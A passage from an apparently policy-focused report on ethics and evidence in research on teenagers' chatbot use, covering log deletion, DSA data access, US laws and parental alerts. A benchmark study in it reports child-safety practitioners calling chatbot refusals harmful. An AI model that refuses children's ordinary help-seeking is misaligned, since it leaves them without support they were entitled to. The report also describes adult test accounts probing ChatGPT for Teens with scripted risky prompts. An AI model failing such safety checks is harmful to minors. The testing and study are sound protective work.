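5. If NIH issues the Certificate, the team updates its consent forms.

Researchers should apply for a Certificate of Confidentiality well before recruiting starts, because the online system may be unavailable. It closed temporarily and had reopened by September 2025, according to UW–Madison IRB's *CoCs for Non-NIH-Funded Research* (2025). If a Certificate expires during a long study, NIH's *Change Request Memo* (2024) requires researchers to tell anyone who joins afterward that it doesn't protect them.

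### Withdrawal and deletion

A teenager who donates a log at 14 may want to withdraw it at 15. Whether the team can delete it depends on whether they chose at the start to keep a record of who donated each log.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* kept no such record. The researchers needed students' email addresses to pay them, and stored these separately from the conversations. After payment, they replaced each address with a one-way hash, a code that software can produce from an address but can't easily turn back into one. Someone who stole the conversations would not also get a list of the students who wrote them, but the researchers could not find a particular student's history to delete it. The consent form promised a right to withdraw at any time but explained that conversations could not be deleted once donated, so in practice students could only stop taking part.

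This was defensible for adults who had read the form, but it is a poor choice for teenagers, who may not remember everything in the log and may see it differently a year later. It would also prevent a clinician from calling a donor whose log described a suicide plan.

Researchers can get much of the same protection while keeping deletion possible for longer. They can store names and conversations separately, with a key that connects the two, and destroy the key on a date the teenagers know in advance. They can also give each teenager a random code at upload. After the key is destroyed, a teenager who still has the code can use it to have their conversations deleted without giving a name, but many will lose it.

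The following schedule is a suggestion for a study of donated logs.

| | Who can open it | When the team deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Original upload | Two members of staff and the clinician | After the safety review and the check of the de-identified copy, and within 60 days |
| Contact details and key | One person who doesn't analyze the logs | One year after upload |
| De-identified conversations | The researchers, on a secure server | Five years after the main results appear |
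| Labels and counts | Anyone, once the team has merged small groups | Never |

These dates also have to comply with other rules. Razi and colleagues followed the retention policies of their university, their state and the National Science Foundation. Universities usually have to keep signed consent forms for at least three years after a study ends. Because the forms contain names, they should be stored separately from the logs. Deletion also has to include backups and any copies other researchers hold under an agreement.

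The team can't remove one teenager's data from a published percentage, and it may not be able to remove the influence of one log from a model it has already trained. The assent form should therefore state when the team will publish results and train any model. About a month before the team destroys the key, it should send the teenager a neutrally worded reminder that this is the last easy chance to withdraw.

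## What this means for youth safety policy

Legislators and regulators are writing rules for teenagers' use of chatbots, and companies are changing their products, in most cases before outside researchers have seen many real conversations. Research on chat logs can inform these decisions if policymakers don't use it to justify claims it doesn't support. Laws also affect the research, because they can give researchers access to a company's records or give teenagers a new reason to hide what they do.

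### Which evidence supports which claim

Suppose a legislator argues that companion chatbots engage in sexual role-play with minors, that this is common, and that it harms them. A study that settles the first claim may provide no evidence about the other two.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Donated logs | A chatbot replied to a minor in a certain way, and the exchange developed as it did | How common such exchanges are |
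| Monitoring data | How often a theme comes up among the monitored users | How often it comes up among other teenagers, or what effect it has |
| Test accounts | How a product responds to particular messages under known settings | How often teenagers send such messages, or how they react to the replies |
| Randomized trials of a feature | Whether the feature changes behavior or well-being | Effects on harms too rare to appear in the trial |

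One authentic log from a known minor is enough to disprove a company's claim that its chatbot never does something. Logs also show who raised a subject and whether the chatbot continued after the teenager tried to stop, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether the product should change. But the absence of a behavior from donated logs is only weak evidence that it is rare. The conversations in *YouthSafe* contained only 66 of the 91 types of risk on the researchers' list, and with so few donors, the other 25 could still be common.

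Yu and colleagues also tested existing safety filters on their combined real and synthetic data. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the filters scored between 0.09 and 0.73, while the team's own software scored 0.88. The filters' scores are a good reason to doubt that a general-purpose filter is enough to protect minors. However, the scores measure agreement with the researchers' labels, so they don't show that the new software would prevent harm.

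Monitoring data are better for tracking change. The Aura keystroke study ended in September 2025, two months before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. Later records from the same families could show whether those young users stopped role-playing or moved to another app, but not whether they were better off.

To find that out, researchers would need a comparison group. They could not ethically assign teenagers to a chatbot they believed was harmful, but they could randomly give some of the teenagers who had agreed to take part a protective feature, such as more frequent break reminders.

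### Test accounts and ChatGPT for Teens

Adults can test a chatbot by registering an account for an invented teenager and sending scripted messages from it. No minor takes part, so the testers don't need parental permission or assent, and they can raise subjects that no researcher should ask a real 14-year-old to raise.

The largest recent example concerns ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers ran a full set of prompts in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, for more than 4,000 prompts in total. In October, the institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now.

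Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. The table lists the main failures alongside OpenAI's replies, most of which come from *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026).

| What the testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| No parental alerts on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, despite explicit discussion of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
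| ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made | Larger-scale data show that under-18 users saw hotline information more often during the period |
| Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the user claimed to be 13 | Age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protections in the meantime |
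| Teenagers could leave Study mode during hours set by a parent | The flexibility is deliberate |

The dispute over alerts matters most for safety. The testers did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and the institute suggests that alerts depend on an account's history. OpenAI's explanation fits the same results, because an account that is weeks old has had time to finish linking. The testers could settle the question by linking new accounts, waiting two days and then sending the same messages. Even if OpenAI is right, parents need a clear notice that alerts won't work until linking is finished.

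Both sides could be right about crisis referrals. Suppose 1,000 conversations in June warrant a referral, and ChatGPT refers the user in 750 of them. In September, 2,000 conversations warrant one, and it refers the user in 1,400. Referrals have nearly doubled, but the share it misses has risen from 25% to 30%. To rebut the finding, OpenAI would need to publish both the number of referrals and the number of conversations that warranted one.

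Test accounts are least suited to judging age prediction. OpenAI's system takes into account when people use ChatGPT and what they talk about. An adult working through a script doesn't behave like a 13-year-old who asks about algebra after school, so the system might work better with real teenagers, though it might work worse with those trying to look older. But a parent could reasonably expect a chatbot to act immediately once it has acknowledged a user's claim to be 13.

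Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports, and it also campaigns on children's online safety. These interests could bias its rating in opposite directions, and the harsh rating suggests that the funding did not buy a favorable one. Outsiders could judge the results more easily if the institute released its less sensitive prompts, the time each account was linked, and the time of each message.

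### What child safety experts think of the benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the replies. Many child safety benchmarks count a refusal as a safe answer. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 American practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, whether they agreed.

The researchers based their scenarios on documented cases of harm to children. They used a language model to draft 100, then chose 12 that covered problems such as abuse, bullying, eating disorders and isolation. They sent these to real chatbots and selected two contrasting replies to each. In interviews lasting about an hour, each practitioner saw two or three scenarios with both replies and judged whether each reply would leave the child better or worse off.

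The practitioners repeatedly called refusal harmful. A teenager who finally asks for help and gets none may conclude that nobody will ever help. They also disliked long replies, which younger children wouldn't finish, and advice that assumed a parent was safe to talk to. Some replies contained nothing a filter would block but missed an obvious danger in the question. The practitioners preferred chatbots that asked about the situation, responded warmly and directed the child to a person who could help.

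The practitioners sometimes disagreed. When a reply told a child to talk to their mother, one practitioner thought this advice could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. A benchmark with a single correct answer would hide that disagreement.

Cha and colleagues acknowledge limits to the study. The conversations were invented and consisted of one message and one reply, so the practitioners couldn't see a problem build up over weeks. Practitioners also mostly know young people who have reached a service, and many who confide in chatbots have not. Five of the six researchers were affiliated with Microsoft, which makes a chatbot and might welcome a finding that a refusal isn't always the safe answer. The finding is still plausible and bears directly on the ChatGPT for Teens tests. Counting crisis referrals is better than counting refusals, but a referral that frightens a teenager away doesn't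 help much. One practitioner thought young people would ignore a hotline whose name implied violence they didn't believe they had experienced.

Donated logs could improve these benchmarks by supplying realistic wording and longer exchanges. The teenagers would have to agree to this use, and the team should rewrite their conversations before any company sees them.

### Access to company data in Europe

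The European Union has the most developed law on researchers' access to platform data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet use the law to obtain ChatGPT data. Article 40 still doesn't cover standalone companion apps such as Character.AI.

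The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that it is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations don't involve a web search. They argue that ordinary chat might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Whether the designation covers most of what researchers want to study about teenagers depends on that argument, because teenagers who confide in ChatGPT usually aren't using search.

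The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out how researchers can request data that isn't public:

1. The researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include risks to minors and to mental well-being, or the measures a company takes against them.
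2. They apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the company is established makes the decision, which for OpenAI would be Ireland's.
3. Within 80 working days, or about four months, that regulator sends the company a formal request or explains why it can't. It can take longer if it gives notice and reasons.
4. The regulator also decides how the researchers will see the data. It can require them to work in a secure environment.
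5. The company can ask for changes. Commercial secrecy may justify tighter security, but it isn't an automatic ground for refusal.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications for data access by May 19, nearly seven months after the process opened, and regulators were still assessing them. A separate provision covers publicly available data, and Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, expects researchers to consider that option first (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). That provision won't help much with research on chatbots, because almost all conversations with them are private.

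The law also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. These would not be enough for a researcher who needs to read conversations. For minors, though, aggregated data is a sensible starting point, since nobody in the company's records has agreed to take part in a study. Article 40 can oblige OpenAI to provide data, but that doesn't make it ethical for a researcher to read a 14-year-old's messages without the teenager's knowledge.

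The United Kingdom is still deciding what to do. In September 2026, an expert taskforce concluded that researchers there face significant barriers to accessing social media data, including data on children's well-being (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, who led the writing of the taskforce's report, asks in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) who will be able to check whether new protections for teenagers work. Chatbots raise the same problem, but a British law that covered only social media would leave them out.

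### American inquiries, reports and bills

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to minors, enforce age limits, make money from engagement and use what people type. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry has apparently not produced a public report yet. A similar FTC study of social media and video services, which began in December 2020, took almost four years to produce one.

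The FTC also opened a wider investigation of AI safety in September 2026, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The subpoenas described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* are part of that investigation, not the companion chatbot inquiry. Neither inquiry gives researchers a right to see anything. The FTC could still help them by publishing how each company counts minors and defines a crisis, because outsiders need this to compare the companies' figures.

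California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and publish details of it. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 1, 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports can't contain personal information about users, and the office will publish the data.

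This protects privacy well, but the count has the same flaw as OpenAI's hotline figures. The law also doesn't require separate figures for minors. California could make the reports much more useful by asking for the number of active users in each age group and for an independent check of how many referrals the software missed in a sample of conversations.

Some legislators want to go further and keep minors off companion chatbots altogether. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require companies to verify users' ages and prohibit them from offering AI companions to minors. On the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, objecting that its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban on minors' use of such tools.

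### What an age ban does to research

The GUARD Act would penalize companies, not teenagers. But a 15-year-old who got past an age check would probably have lied about their age or borrowed an adult's identification, and donating a dated chat log to a study would mean admitting this. The teenager could lose the account or get into trouble with a parent. A parent who had lent their identification might refuse permission for the study to avoid admitting it. An ethics committee would have to count these risks too, which would make it harder to classify the study as minimal risk.

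A ban can also appear to work better than it does. Suppose 300 of 1,000 teenagers use companion chatbots before a ban and 150 continue afterward. If everyone answered honestly before the ban but only half of the remaining users admit to it afterward, surveys would show a fall from 300 to 75, or 75%, when the true fall was 50%. The company's records could mislead researchers even more, because the remaining teenagers would be listed as adults. Those teenagers might also be the ones most attached to a chatbot or with the fewest people to talk to, and the ban would give them a reason not to tell an adult if a conversation went wrong.

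Age checks can create another gap in the data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise online platforms against age checks that identify people unambiguously, and against permanently storing a user's age or age range on the basis of the Digital Services Act's child protection article alone. This protects privacy, but a chatbot company that followed the same advice might be unable to pick out teenagers' records for a study.

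If companion chatbots seriously harm minors, preventing the harm matters more than being able to measure it, so none of this is a decisive argument against a ban. But a legislature that passes a ban should pay for anonymous surveys before and after it takes effect, and state in the law that taking part in approved research can't be used against a minor or their family. Researchers could also invite people who have just turned 18 to donate conversations from when they were minors. These donors could consent for themselves and would have less to fear, although their logs would come from products as they were a year or more earlier.

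### Parental alerts and research confidentiality

ChatGPT's alerts to parents resemble the policy that suits most chat log studies, under which researchers tell parents when a teenager's words reveal one of a defined set of dangers. Far fewer adolescents reported suicidal thoughts when researchers said they would tell parents, so alerts might also lead teenagers to confide less in chatbots.

That evidence applies only partly to chatbots. The adolescents were answering a researcher's question after reading a consent form, whereas a chatbot user raises the subject unprompted and may have forgotten that a parent linked the account months ago. A teenager who worries about an alert can also open a different chatbot in seconds. That makes it easier to keep talking about the subject, but the other chatbot may have weaker protections. Nobody seems to have measured how often teenagers stay silent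 or switch.

Suppose 100 teenagers would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if no parent could find out. If alerts lead 40 of them to keep quiet or go elsewhere, and the software alerts parents in 70% of the remaining cases, 42 families learn of the danger, which may save lives. But the company sees 60 disclosures instead of 100 and could mistake the drop for an improvement in teenagers' mental health. A test account can't detect this effect, because alerts to parents don't deter an adult tester.

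A company that introduces alerts gradually could find out more by inviting teenagers with and without alerts to take an anonymous survey run by independent researchers. The survey would ask about suicidal thoughts and whom they had told. If the two groups had similar thoughts but the group with alerts had told fewer people or chatbots, the alerts were probably deterring teenagers from disclosing those thoughts.

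One practitioner in the benchmark study thought a chatbot shouldn't tell children that school staff are mandated reporters, because this could scare them out of seeking help. Researchers can't follow that advice, because teenagers have to know about the duty to report before they agree to take part. A company should be equally open with teenagers about its alerts, and it should be honest with parents too. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media argued in Harrison Dupré (2026), *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who believed the announcements would expect the chatbot to tell them if their child was in trouble. Parents who rely on an alert that never arrives may stop looking for other signs.

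Cha and colleagues warn that alerts to parents may also reach a guardian who is harming the child. They mention OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which lets users nominate an adult for the company to notify if it detects a risk of self-harm. Letting teenagers choose from several adults, with a parent's agreement in advance, would bring product alerts closer to good research practice. Researchers should ask donors whether and when a parent linked to their account, because donors may have left more out of their conversations with the AI after that date.

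### Secure access, safety protocols and youth boards

The most useful change in the United States would be a secure system for studying company data, along the lines of Article 40. The usual objection is privacy, which is a serious concern when the data are minors' conversations. A system with two levels of access could address much of that concern. At the first level, approved researchers would send code to the company and receive only totals, such as how often a chatbot continued a sexual role-play despite having information that the user was a minor. At the second, they could read conversations in a secure environment, but only those of teenagers who had agreed, with a parent's permission unless an ethics committee had waived that requirement.

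The totals are only as accurate as the company's labels, and a company that runs the system could see what researchers are looking for and fix the embarrassing cases first. An independent body should therefore hold the system, check a sample of the labels and publish the results even if the company objects. Companies could pay for this through a compulsory fee, so that no company could punish a critical study by withdrawing funding.

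Standard safety protocols for research would be cheaper. Funders could require every team studying teenagers' conversations to publish its threshold for acting, its response time and who makes the decisions. Universities could share an on-call clinical service, since a small team might not be able to afford a clinician every weekend. In the earlier example, 1,000 donated logs required about 66 hours of clinical work. Ten such studies a year would need about 660 hours, well under half of one full-time post, though keeping someone on call would add to the cost. The standard should specify what a team must decide and disclose, but allow slower responses in studies of old logs.

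Youth advisory boards cost even less, and they can catch problems that adults miss, such as an invitation that would reveal something private about a teenager to a parent, or a consent form that nobody their age would finish reading. But the members are usually confident volunteers with supportive adults, and they may know little about the teenagers who rely most on chatbots. A company can also appoint a friendly board and cite its approval. A board would be more credible if an outside organization chose and paid its members, recruited some through youth shelters and mental health services, and let them publish their objections. Members should review the plans and forms but not the chat logs, since most teenagers would be even less willing to have their conversations read by people their own age than by adults.
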